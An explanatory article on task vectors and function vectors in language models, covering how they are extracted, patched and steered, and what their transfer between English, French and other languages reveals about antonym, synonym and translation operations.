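# Cross-lingual transfer of task vectors for antonyms, synonyms and translation

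## Task vectors and how they are moved between prompts

A task vector is a list of numbers that researchers copy from a language model while it processes one prompt and insert into the same model while it processes another. If the first prompt shows a few pairs of opposites, such as "hot → cold" and "big → small", the model will often produce an opposite in the second prompt too, even though that prompt contains no request for one. Two research groups described such vectors in 2023, and both ran their antonym experiments only in English. In cross-lingual transfer, the two prompts are in different languages.

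Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested a case of this kind on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They ran the model on fifty prompts of French antonym pairs and condensed its internal activity into one vector. Then they added this vector while the model was processing a different prompt, which ended with the English word "salty" and an arrow. Finding an antonym is the *operation*, and "salty" is the *operand*, the word to which the operation applies. French is the *extraction language* and English the *application language*. The model could output "sweet", a French opposite, or a word that is not an opposite. The output gives some evidence of whether the vector contains the operation alone or the operation combined with the language of the examples.

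### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Given a prompt $p$, a model $f$ assigns token $y$ the probability $f(p)[y]$. If $f(p)[\text{sweet}] = 0.02$, the model gives "sweet" a 2% chance of coming next.

Between input and output lies a stack of layers. GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, has 28 of them, and Llama 2 70B has 80. At every layer each token has its own vector, the hidden state, which in GPT-J is 4,096 numbers long. A layer does not compute this vector afresh. It adds something to the vector from the layer below, so that

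$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of a small feed-forward network, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$ in that layer. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the usual name for this running sum, the *residual stream*. The hidden state of the last token, after the last layer, determines the next-token probabilities.

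Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token position to another. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes each head as weighting the earlier positions, gathering information from them and adding the result to the residual stream at the current position. GPT-J has 16 heads in each layer, 448 in all.

A few-shot prompt contains several solved examples followed by an unsolved query, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →". Models can often continue such a prompt correctly without further training, an ability called in-context learning. A zero-shot prompt contains only the query. In the few-shot case, the model makes its prediction at the last token, but the evidence about the operation is in the earlier examples. Only attention heads move information between positions, so they must carry that evidence forward. The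 search for task vectors therefore concentrates on the last token and, in one of the two founding methods, on the heads.

### Activation patching

Both methods build on *activation patching*, which replaces an internal activation in one run of the model with one recorded in another run to see how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the second (source) prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the first (destination) prompt with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. If "Paris" becomes more likely and "Rome" less so, that activation is related to the landmark. Repeating this over all layers or heads shows where the relevant information is located.

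Patching can only reveal what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate where the model stores the language, but might leave the components that recall the fact untouched. Patching from an intact prompt into a corrupted one tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching in the reverse direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree. If the answer requires two heads, restoring either one alone does nothing, so a search that restores one head at a time will miss both.

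### Replacing a hidden state

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, patched the whole hidden state at a single position. Their prompts ended in an arrow, and they expected the arrow's hidden state at an intermediate layer to represent the operation. Because this state could also contain information about the query, they extracted it using a dummy query, an unrelated word such as "plum", after the examples. They then ran the model on a new query and an arrow, with no examples. At the chosen layer, they replaced the arrow's hidden state with the saved one and let the remaining layers run as usual. They picked the layer by trying each one on a development set.

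They did this for 18 tasks in seven models: three sizes of LLaMA, three of Pythia, and GPT-J. Averaged over tasks, the patched models kept roughly 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt. Without examples or a patch, accuracy was 10–20%. The results for LLaMA 13B on antonyms and translation were as follows.

| Task | Query alone | Query with task vector | Query with examples |
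|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms (English) | 19% | 74% | 80% |
| English to French | 15% | 70% | 84% |
| English to Spanish | 5% | 78% | 82% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Spanish to English | 29% | 76% | 88% |

The antonym scores for LLaMA 7B and 30B are similar, at 74% and 76% with the vector. Without it, the two models still gave the antonym for 33% and 37% of queries when the prompt was only a word followed by an arrow. That prompt is apparently enough of a hint in many cases, so part of the antonym score does not come from the vector.

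Hendel and colleagues then tested whether the vector would still determine the output if the prompt contained examples of a different task. They gave a model examples of present-tense verbs changed to the past tense and inserted the vector for changing verbs to their "-ing" forms. The model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairings of conflicting tasks, the model performed the inserted vector's task 77% and 78% of the time.

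They also converted the vectors directly into token probabilities, as if each were the hidden state of the last layer. For French-to-English translation in LLaMA 13B, the top twenty tokens included "English" and "translate", although neither word had appeared in the prompts. This suggests that the vector contains some information about the output language, but the evidence is weak because the same conversion in Pythia 12B gave mostly single letters and common words such as "in" and "and".

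### Building a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) independently reached a similar result in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They first averaged the last token's hidden state at layer 12 of GPT-J over many antonym prompts. When they added this average to the hidden state of a zero-shot prompt, the model gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. Because a full hidden state contains much besides the operation, they then looked for a cleaner signal in the outputs of individual attention heads.

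The procedure starts with clean prompts. For each task $t$ (antonyms, say) they took 100 prompts with ten correct examples each, keeping only prompts that the model answered correctly. For every head they recorded the output at the last token and averaged it over the prompts:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Here $P_t$ is the set of clean prompts. The average smooths away the particular words and keeps what the prompts have in common, including the operation and, if they are all in the same language, that language.

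Next come the scrambled prompts, 25 for each task. These contain the same kind of examples with the outputs shuffled, as in "hot → small, big → cold, clean →", so that no consistent relation is left for the model to pick up. The researchers ran the model on a scrambled prompt $\tilde p$, replaced the output of one head with that head's clean average, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rose. This is the causal indirect effect:

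$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] \;-\; f(\tilde p)[y]$$

In an invented example, the model gives "dirty" a probability of 0.02 on the scrambled prompt above and 0.31 when one head is patched, so the effect of that head on this prompt is 0.31 − 0.02 = 0.29. On a second scrambled prompt, the same patch raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.05 to 0.10, an effect of 0.05. The head's mean effect over the two prompts is 0.17. Another head might have effects of 0.01 and 0.00, for a mean of 0.005.

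Averaging over all scrambled prompts $\tilde P_t$ of each task, and then over the set of tasks $T$, gives the *average indirect effect* of the head:

$$\text{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{1}{|\tilde P_t|}\sum_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t}\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p)$$

Real values are much smaller than those in the example. The strongest head in GPT-J scored about 0.053, and the strongest in Llama 2 70B about 0.037. Most of the high-scoring heads are in the early-middle or middle layers and attend mainly to the output words of the examples in the prompt.

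Todd and colleagues ranked the heads by this score and kept the top ones: 10 of the 448 in GPT-J, 20 in Llama 2 7B, 100 in Llama 2 70B. Since the score averages over tasks (18 of them for GPT-J), the selected set $A$ is the same for antonyms as for translation. Only the average outputs differ from task to task. Their sum is the *function vector*:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

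To apply the function vector, they added it to the last token's hidden state at one layer of a new run, $h_\ell := h_\ell + v_t$, usually about a third of the way through the model (layer 9 in GPT-J). For example, with vectors of two numbers instead of 4,096, if the two selected heads have average outputs (0.4, −0.1) and (0.2, 0.3), the function vector is their sum, (0.6, 0.2), and a hidden state of (1.0, 0.5) becomes (1.6, 0.7). All the heads' outputs are added at layer 9, even though one of the ten heads in GPT-J is in layer 24. The justification is that the layers all add to the same residual stream, so vectors from nearby layers are roughly interchangeable. The group also tried adding each head's average at its own layer. In zero-shot prompts, this worked about as well for most of their six main tasks, but less well for English–French translation.

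The vector triggers a computation in the later layers rather than turning one word into another itself. Todd and colleagues show this for antonyms. If a fixed offset $v$ led from each word to its opposite, then big + $v$ = small and small + $v$ = big, so $2v = 0$, and "big" and "small" would be the same word. The later layers must therefore find the opposite. Consistent with this, the vector's effect drops sharply when the researchers add it after about layer 48 of 80 in Llama 2 70B.

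### What the vectors did in English prompts

Across six tasks, including antonyms and English–French translation, GPT-J answered 5.5% of zero-shot queries correctly without the function vector and 57.5% with it. Llama 2 70B's accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These percentages cover only queries the model could answer when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. Including the other queries made little difference to the GPT-J results. In a separate zero-shot comparison, Todd and colleagues report 48.2% for the antonym vector and 44.7% for the English–French vector. The synonym vector had little visible effect in GPT-J.

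They also tested the vector in ordinary sentences with no question-and-answer format. They replaced *x* with a word, added the vector at the last token and at every generated token, and counted a success if the right word appeared within five tokens. Each cell gives GPT-J's success rate without and with the vector.

| Sentence | Antonym vector | English–French vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% → 55.2% | 0.0% → 51.2% |
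| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% → 67.7% | 0.1% → 41.7% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% → 61.1% | 0.0% → 19.0% |
| (a longer sentence about looking *x* up in a dictionary) | 2.7% → 46.0% | 0.1% → 45.6% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% → 52.7% | 0.3% → 44.2% |

The last row is the strongest test of the antonym vector because the sentence calls for a synonym. With the vector, GPT-J still gave an antonym more than half the time, completing the sentence about "erroneous" with "correct".

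Todd and colleagues give sample completions for English–Spanish translation in natural text, but no success rates. "Children" became "niños" and "attacking" became "atacar". In several samples, the text after the translated word also switched to Spanish or to a mixture of Spanish and English. The French vector had a similar effect, with GPT-J continuing in French after translating "knight" as "chevalier". A translation vector can therefore influence the language of whole stretches of output, even though the examples used to create it showed only single-word translations.

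Accuracy is a coarse measure of a task vector's effect, particularly for translation. The zero-shot tests count an answer as correct only if the model's most probable token matches the first token of the expected answer. With the English–French vector, GPT-J failed this test on "wolf", although the first token of "loup" was among those whose probability rose most. For "advertisement", the dataset expects "publicité", but the vector also raised the probability of the first tokens of "annonce", another valid translation.

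All the antonym experiments of 2023 used English prompts both to extract the vector and to apply it. Todd and colleagues varied the form of the prompt, using 20 templates with different labels and punctuation, and zero-shot accuracy over their six tasks was 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without it. But the templates were all in English, so a vector for "opposite" and a vector for "English opposite" would have scored the same in every test. The translation results also leave open whether a vector transfers between languages, since a vector from English–French examples was applied to prompts where the correct answer was again the French word for an English one.

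Later work gives some reason to think that such vectors may depend on how a prompt presents the task. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, repeated the procedure on newer models, including Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and extended it to written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". Vectors from instructions also worked, raising zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But they came largely from different heads. The top 20 heads for examples and the top 20 for instructions had 7 in common in the Llama 3.2 3B models and 4 in the Llama 3.1 8B models. If the way a task is stated matters this much within English, a change of language could well matter too.

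The method also does not work everywhere. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025)

 reports that function vectors failed to induce tasks in zero-shot prompts on Google's Gemma 3 models, although they did so elsewhere. A vector can therefore fail for reasons that have nothing to do with language.

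### Four kinds of intervention

Researchers studying cross-lingual transfer intervene in the model in four ways, and the same result can mean different things depending on the method.

Patching one head replaces a single term in the sum that makes up the residual stream. Todd's procedure uses this to measure which heads matter, and the effect on the output is usually small.

*Replacing a whole hidden state*, as Hendel and colleagues did, is much more drastic. It carries over everything in the saved state, including any information about the language and layout of the extraction prompt, and erases everything the application prompt had built up at that position and layer. The operand remains available because it has its own earlier position, which attention heads in later layers can still read.

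*Adding a vector*, also known as steering, leaves the existing hidden state in place. If the application prompt is in English and the vector favours French, both influences are present in the sum and the later layers respond to the mixture. The balance depends on a strength factor $\alpha$ in

$$h_\ell := h_\ell + \alpha v$$

Todd and colleagues in effect set $\alpha$ to 1. Opiełka and colleagues tried a range of strengths and reported the best for each model. They did this for both function vectors and their own *concept vectors*, which they build from a different selection of heads. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, searched over layers and strengths and used the maximum accuracy as the measure of a vector's quality. Results from such searches reflect a vector's performance under the best settings, so they are not directly comparable with results from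 a fixed layer and strength.

*Editing learned features* requires an additional tool. Researchers train a second network, for instance a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of many fixed directions, the features, of which only a few are active at a time:

$$h \approx \sum_k s_k d_k$$

where $d_k$ is the direction of feature $k$ and $s_k$ its current strength. They can then set one strength to zero, or raise it, and let the model continue from the altered activations. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) applies this to Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, and finds that features for grammatical number, gender and tense are often common to many languages. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, with related methods. A function vector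 arrives as one block, in which operation and language may be mixed. With features an experimenter can try to change the operation and leave the language alone, provided that the second network has really separated the two.

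## What counts as the correct operation in another language

A researcher testing whether a vector has transferred must first decide which answers to accept, which is harder across two languages than within English. Lindsey and colleagues divide the computation behind an antonym prompt into the operation (antonym), the operand ("small") and the language. When a researcher moves a vector between prompts in different languages, the operation should come from the vector and the operand from the application prompt, but the language could come from either.

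### Possible outputs and what they suggest

Suppose a researcher extracts a vector from French antonym pairs such as "grand → petit" and adds it while the model processes an English prompt ending in "hot →".

| Output | Operation | Language | What it suggests about the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | Antonym | English (application language) | It contains the operation, and the prompt determines the language |
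| froid | Antonym | French (extraction language) | It contains the operation together with information about language |
| chaud | Translation | French | It contains information about language, but the operation did not take effect |
| warm | Synonym | English | It favours words related to the operand without fixing the relation |
| hot | Copying | English | It has not supplied a usable operation, and the model repeats the operand |
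| Same as without the vector | None added | Unchanged | It is too weak, or the model cannot use it at that layer or in that prompt |

A single output is not enough to show that a vector produced the correct operation. A model may answer "cold" in English for reasons unrelated to the vector. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that English is the default output language of Claude 3.5 Haiku, partly because its multilingual features for "large" often act more strongly on the English word than on its equivalents in other languages. In such a model, a French vector could lead to "cold" just because English is the default. The reverse direction is a stricter test because if an English vector produces "froid" in a French prompt, the English default cannot explain the result.

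An output is only informative when compared with the output the model gives to the same prompt without the vector. Opiełka and colleagues apply their vectors to prompts that mix three examples of one operation with two English–French translations. When the three examples are antonyms, the vector only has to strengthen the antonym operation relative to translation. Without a vector, the model tends to continue such a prompt with a French translation, so "chaud" would count as no change, whereas it would be evidence of an effect in a prompt with no translation examples.

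### Invariance and equivariance

If vectors from French and English examples are the same, the vector is *invariant* to the language of the examples. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, define this formally. Let $x$ be a prompt that expresses some concept, such as "antonym", and let $T$ be the set of changes to the prompt that preserve the concept, for instance changes of language or format. A representation $f$ is invariant if

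$$f(t(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } t \in T.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the internal representation, not the model's answer. If $x$ is a list of English antonym pairs and $t$ replaces them with French pairs, an invariant $f$ gives the same vector for both lists. The model should still give different answers, "cold" for "hot" and "froid" for "chaud".

*Equivariance* means that the representation changes in step with the input. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, give the example of an image: when someone rotates it, an equivariant model's representation rotates accordingly. In symbols,

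$$f(t(x)) = t'(f(x))$$

where $t'$ is the change to the representation that corresponds to $t$. Invariance is the special case in which $t'$ does nothing. For language, $t'$ might be a fixed shift from "English" to "French". The claim has content only if the same shift works for many operations, turning the English antonym vector into the French antonym vector and the English synonym vector into the French synonym vector. If each operation could have its own $t'$, almost any pair of vectors would qualify.

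Olah (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, used "equivariance" for networks that learn several transformed copies of the same feature. Lindsey and colleagues use the word similarly for features that are active at an opening quotation mark in English text and their counterparts for French and Chinese. These features track the language of the prompt and help the model answer in that language. Opiełka and colleagues, in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, apply the term to function vectors, because vectors from French prompts favour French antonyms and vectors from multiple-choice prompts favour the opening bracket of an answer option.

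Both uses fit the definition, but they lead to opposite expectations about transfer. With Lindsey's language features, the experimenter changes the operation and leaves the features in the application prompt, so the answer should be in the application language. Opiełka's function vectors also encode the extraction language, so when the experimenter moves them to a new prompt, the answer should be in the extraction language. The next table shows the expected output of two idealised vectors, with "hot" as the operand in English prompts and "chaud" in French ones.

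| Extraction language | Application language | Vector for "opposite" | Vector for "opposite, in the language of the examples" |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | cold | cold |
| French | French | froid | froid |
| French | English | cold | froid |
| English | French | froid | cold |

Only the last two rows distinguish the vectors.

Real vectors are never exactly equal, so researchers measure invariance by degree. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues caution in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* that what "invariance" means depends strongly on context. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compares function vectors from English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian examples and reports similarities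 of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3-8B and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper takes this as support for a shared representation of the task.

Such figures need to be compared with those for other tasks. In Llama 3.1 70B, Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors from prompts of the same question type had a mean similarity of 0.90, even though the prompts covered seven operations. Two vectors can therefore be very similar because their prompts have the same layout. It would be stronger evidence if vectors for one operation in two languages were more alike than vectors for two operations in one language.

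It is also unclear how much similarity is enough. Opiełka and colleagues (2025) report that their concept vectors had a mean similarity of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. French vectors steered an English prompt about as well as English vectors did, but vectors from multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect.

### When a synonym is also a translation

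Antonyms are convenient for these tests because "cold", "froid" and "chaud" are different words. Synonyms cause more trouble. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, use a notation that makes the difficulty plain. They write $w(C^\ell)$ for the set of words that express concept $C$ in language $\ell$, so that $w(\text{CAT}^{\text{German}})$ contains "Katze" and "Kater". In these terms:

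- an English synonym of "hot" is any word in $w(\text{HOT}^{\text{English}})$ except "hot" itself;
- a French translation of "hot" is any word in $w(\text{HOT}^{\text{French}})$;
- a French synonym of "hot" is also any word in $w(\text{HOT}^{\text{French}})$, since "hot" is not a French word and there is nothing to exclude.

The last two sets are identical. If a French synonym vector makes a model answer "chaud" to an English prompt, the model may have found a synonym and expressed it in French, or it may have translated the operand. Collecting more data on that answer can't show which it did.

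Todd and colleagues added an English–French translation vector to GPT-J as it processed an unfinished sentence saying that the word "link" can be understood as a synonym for something. The model completed it with "lien", the French for "link", and continued in French. "Lien" fits both the sentence, which needs a synonym, and the vector, which should produce a translation.

Translation vectors can also promote English synonyms. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) added translation vectors to English words and listed the tokens whose probability rose most. For "fridge" in Gemma 2 2B, these included "refrigerator" as well as "refrigerador" and "Kühlschrank". For "restaurant", they included "eatery". A vector that favours any other word with the same meaning would produce such a list, and would be hard to classify as a translation vector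 or a synonym vector.

One way to distinguish synonymy from translation is to keep the operand and the expected answer in the same language. If a French prompt asks about "petit" and the model answers "minuscule", it has not translated anything. Another way is to use loose synonyms. "Brûlant" ("burning hot") is a reasonable French synonym for "hot", but a translator would usually choose "chaud". This helps only if the answer key distinguishes loose synonyms from translations, and synonym dictionaries differ in how loose a synonym they allow.

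### Three readings of "the same translation task"

The language of the answer is part of the task in translation, but it is separate from the operation of finding an antonym. Researchers can therefore mean different things when they ask whether a vector from English–French translation pairs performs "the same operation" with other languages. They could mean that it translates *into French*, *into the other language* of whatever pair is in use, or *into some other language*.

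| Reading | English "dog", no other cue | French "chien", in a French–English prompt | Spanish "perro", in a Spanish–German prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into French | chien | chien (a copy) | chien |
| Into the other language | chien | dog | Hund |
| Into some other language | chien, perro, Hund and others | dog, perro, Hund and others | dog, chien, Hund and others |

In the ordinary English–French test (first column), "chien" is correct under all three readings. The correct answer differs between readings only when the input language or the expected output language changes.

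The choice of reading determines what belongs in $T$, the set of changes that preserve the concept. If the task is "into French", replacing the French answers with Spanish ones changes the task, so an invariant representation need not stay the same. If it is "into some other language", the replacement preserves the task and the representation should not change. Opiełka and colleagues took the second reading in 2025 when they counted English–French and German–Spanish prompts as two versions of a single translation concept. Laiyk and colleagues test the widest reading by checking the correct translation of each English word in ten languages. In one of their examples, a translation vector raised "contraseña", "密码" and "heslo" for the operand "password" in Llama 3.2 3B. All three count as correct under the widest reading, but at most one does under the narrowest.

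### Opposites that do not line up

Comparing antonyms across languages assumes that two routes lead to the same place: finding the opposite and then translating it, or translating the word and then finding its opposite. With $A$ for "opposite" and $F$ for "translate into French", the assumption is

$$F(A(x)) = A(F(x)).$$

Translating "hot" into French and then taking its antonym gives "froid", as does taking the antonym first and then translating. For "light", the two orders may give different answers. An English answer key might list "dark" as the opposite, which translates to "sombre", but if the model treats "light" as "léger" (not heavy), the opposite is "lourd". Both answers are valid antonyms for different senses of "light". Even within one language, whether two words are opposites depends on context. For example, "boy" and "man" are opposites if age matters, but otherwise close in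 meaning.

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka and colleagues produced their French and Spanish word pairs by translating English ones with DeepL, a machine translation service. This makes the datasets parallel, but it does not guarantee that every translated pair is a natural pair of opposites. One sample Spanish prompt pairs the masculine "inmaduro" with the feminine "madura". Such a mismatch would matter little to a vector averaged over fifty prompts, but a model that gave the matching form, "maduro", could be marked wrong. *MultiLexBATS*, a parallel dataset of word relations adapted to 15 languages, including Bambara, Lithuanian and Albanian, allows a wider comparison.

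Some concepts have no single-word counterpart in another language, so an answer key in that language has nothing to list for them. Dumas and colleagues give the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature, as an example of the kind of concept they did not study.

### Four measures

Suppose the model gives the following probabilities after the English prompt "hot →". The numbers are invented, and the correct answer is "cold".

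| Token | No vector | English antonym vector | French antonym vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.02 (rank 8) | 0.80 (rank 1) | 0.30 (rank 2) |
| froid | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.45 (rank 1) |
| All others together | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

*Top-1 accuracy* is the share of prompts for which the model's most probable token is correct. The French vector scores 0 here, and would also score 0 if the output were "warm", "hot" or a comma. Accuracy doesn't measure how the model failed, so it can't distinguish a missing operation from an answer in an unwanted language.

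The *change in probability* records smaller effects:

$$\Delta P = P_{\text{after}}(y) - P_{\text{before}}(y)$$

For $y$ = "cold", the French vector scores 0.30 − 0.02 = +0.28. Opiełka and colleagues average this quantity over 100 prompts for each operation. A positive average does not mean that the model would output the word, and it can come from large gains on a few prompts. The average also covers only the word that the researcher chose to track. Reporting only +0.28 for "cold" would suggest moderate success and omit the larger rise of "froid", from 0.01 to 0.45.

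Laiyk and colleagues use the *change in rank*. They sort all tokens by probability and count how many places the correct one moves up:

$$\Delta\text{rank} = \text{rank}_{\text{before}}(y) - \text{rank}_{\text{after}}(y)$$

Here "cold" moves from 8th to 2nd, a gain of 6. Rank can reveal an effect on words that are still too improbable to appear in the output, which is useful when one vector might affect ten languages. But a token that climbs from 10,000th place to 5,000th is still far from the top, as Laiyk and colleagues acknowledge, while a climb of one place, from 2nd to 1st, changes the answer. A few words that start far down the ranking can also dominate an average. A small gain is ambiguous too, because a word already near the top has little room to rise. Laiyk and colleagues therefore also report the mean ranks before and after the intervention.

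The fourth measure compares two vectors with each other instead of with an answer key. The *KL divergence* between probability distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Opiełka and colleagues take $p$ from the model with a vector from another language or format, and $q$ from the model with a vector that matches the application prompt. For the French and English vectors above, counting all other tokens as one, the sum is

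$$0.30\ln\tfrac{0.30}{0.80} + 0.45\ln\tfrac{0.45}{0.02} + 0.25\ln\tfrac{0.25}{0.18} \approx 1.19.$$

Most of this comes from "froid", so the measure picks up the intrusion of French that $\Delta P$ for "cold" misses. But it doesn't measure correctness. Two vectors that both lead to "warm" have a low divergence, and so do two that have no effect. Opiełka and colleagues reduce the problem of vectors with no effect by using only the five layers at which the matching vector raises the correct answer most. Weak vectors still have an advantage, because they leave both distributions nearly unchanged.

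All four measures can also change for reasons that have little to do with a vector's content. In a different setting, *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that vectors for individual languages raised average accuracy by 4.9 points and that random vectors of the same size raised it by 1.4 points.

### Which tokens count as the answer

Any measure that tracks a correct answer needs a list of tokens that count as correct. Many words consist of several tokens, and researchers usually score only the first. Todd and colleagues avoided this issue in their English antonym and synonym data by keeping only pairs in which both words are single tokens, but translations of those words may still split. When Opiełka and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 70B on "salty", the English vector raised whole words such as "sweet" and "bland", but the French vector mostly raised fragments: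 "su", "dou" and "ins". The first two fit "sucré" and "doux", both of which can mean "sweet". The third could begin the French "insipide" or the English "insipid", so it is recognizable as the start of an antonym, but its language is unclear.

Whole words can be ambiguous too. The French vector also raised "fade", which means "bland" in French but is also an English word with a different meaning. "Restaurant" is the same in both languages, so a model that outputs it may have translated or copied. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, point out that even "an" is common in English, French and German. They discarded words that begin with the same token as their English equivalents, which left 139 words for Chinese but only 56 for French. Todd and colleagues likewise removed cognates from their translation data. Such filters make the language of an answer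 easier to identify, but they leave out words that the two languages share.

Finally, a question may have several good answers. The original antonym data paired "simple" with both "difficult" and "complex". Todd and colleagues had GPT-4 choose one answer per word and checked its choices by hand, so a model that gives the other answer scores zero. For "salty", the English vector raised "sweet" by 56 percentage points, "fresh" by 16 and "bland" by 6, but an answer key with only "sweet" would count "fresh" and "bland" as wrong.

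Dumas and colleagues handle these problems together. For each concept in each language, they look up all the words in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, and add up the probabilities of the words' first tokens. "Commerce", "magasin" and "boutique" therefore all count as French for "shop". They also make sure that no two sets share a token. For "hot", this procedure would give one total for English opposites, one for French opposites and one for French words meaning "hot". It would still not separate a French synonym from a translation, because those two sets contain the same words.

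## Swapping antonym for synonym in English, French and Chinese

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, "petit" in French and "小" in Chinese. They kept each word and its answer in the same language, so a synonym could not also be a translation. Then they suppressed the features for "antonym" and inserted features for "synonym". Both sets of features came from English prompts, yet the model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt.

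### Features and attribution graphs

Editing one operation is difficult because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore edited features, which they obtained by training a *cross-layer transcoder* to imitate the feed-forward networks of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It has 30 million features across all layers. From the input $x_\ell$ to the feed-forward network of layer $\ell$, it computes the feature strengths $z_\ell$. It then estimates the output of each feed-forward network from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

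$$z_\ell = \sigma(W_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell), \qquad \hat m_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} D_{\ell \to \ell'}\, z_\ell + c_{\ell'}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and $D_{\ell \to \ell'}$ contains the directions that the features of layer $\ell$ add at layer $\ell'$. Researchers look at the texts in which a feature is active and then name it.

An *attribution graph* traces how the features led to one output for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs, and error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Each connection records how much one node directly contributed to another. The researchers remove nodes and connections with little influence and group features with similar roles by hand.

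The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, the researchers change the strength of a group in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself and observe the output. They fixed the groups and their names before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust the groups to suit the results. They estimate that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The antonym case therefore shows that such a mechanism exists in this model, but not how common it is.

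### The circuit for "the opposite of small"

The circuit has much the same structure in all three languages. Early features on the operand represent small size. Each prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, just before the answer, and antonym features become active there in the middle layers. These features help turn "small" into "large", which activates features that promote words for "large".

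At the same position, the language features for quotation marks are active, along with others that respond to the language the document began in. Together they activate later features that select the word for "large" in the right language ("grand" in the French prompt). The French word "contraire" ("opposite") has several tokens, which the model combines before the shared features for oppositeness become active.

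The groups that Lindsey and colleagues labelled multilingual contain 27 features. Of these, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. A feature can be active in a prompt without having much influence on the answer, so the count of 20 overstates how much the circuits share. Both counts exclude the language-specific groups.

The researchers also compared the features active in paragraphs on many topics with those active in their translations. For each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. If 60 features are active in both and 100 in at least one, the overlap is 0.6. The difference in overlap between translations and unrelated paragraphs was largest in the middle layers. Translations overlapped more in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese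 pairs.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a preliminary finding that this overlap grows with the length of the text. In paired English and French paragraphs, the last sentences shared more features than the first. Unrelated paragraphs showed the opposite trend, so the growth is less likely to come from features unrelated to meaning. One-line antonym prompts may therefore show less sharing than longer texts.

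### Three edits

Lindsey and colleagues edited the operation, the operand and the language separately.

| Edit | Position and layers | Origin of the inserted features | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym to synonym | Final token, middle layers | English prompt asking for a synonym of "small" | Synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| "Small" to "hot" | Operand token, early layers | English prompt asking for the opposite of "hot" | Antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
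| One language to another | Final token, first few layers | Prompt in the other language | Antonym of "small" in the other language |

In the first edit, researchers set the antonym features to negative values and activated the synonym features. The English answer changed from "large" to "little", according to a summary in *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*. The features promoting "large" also became weaker, as expected from the graph.

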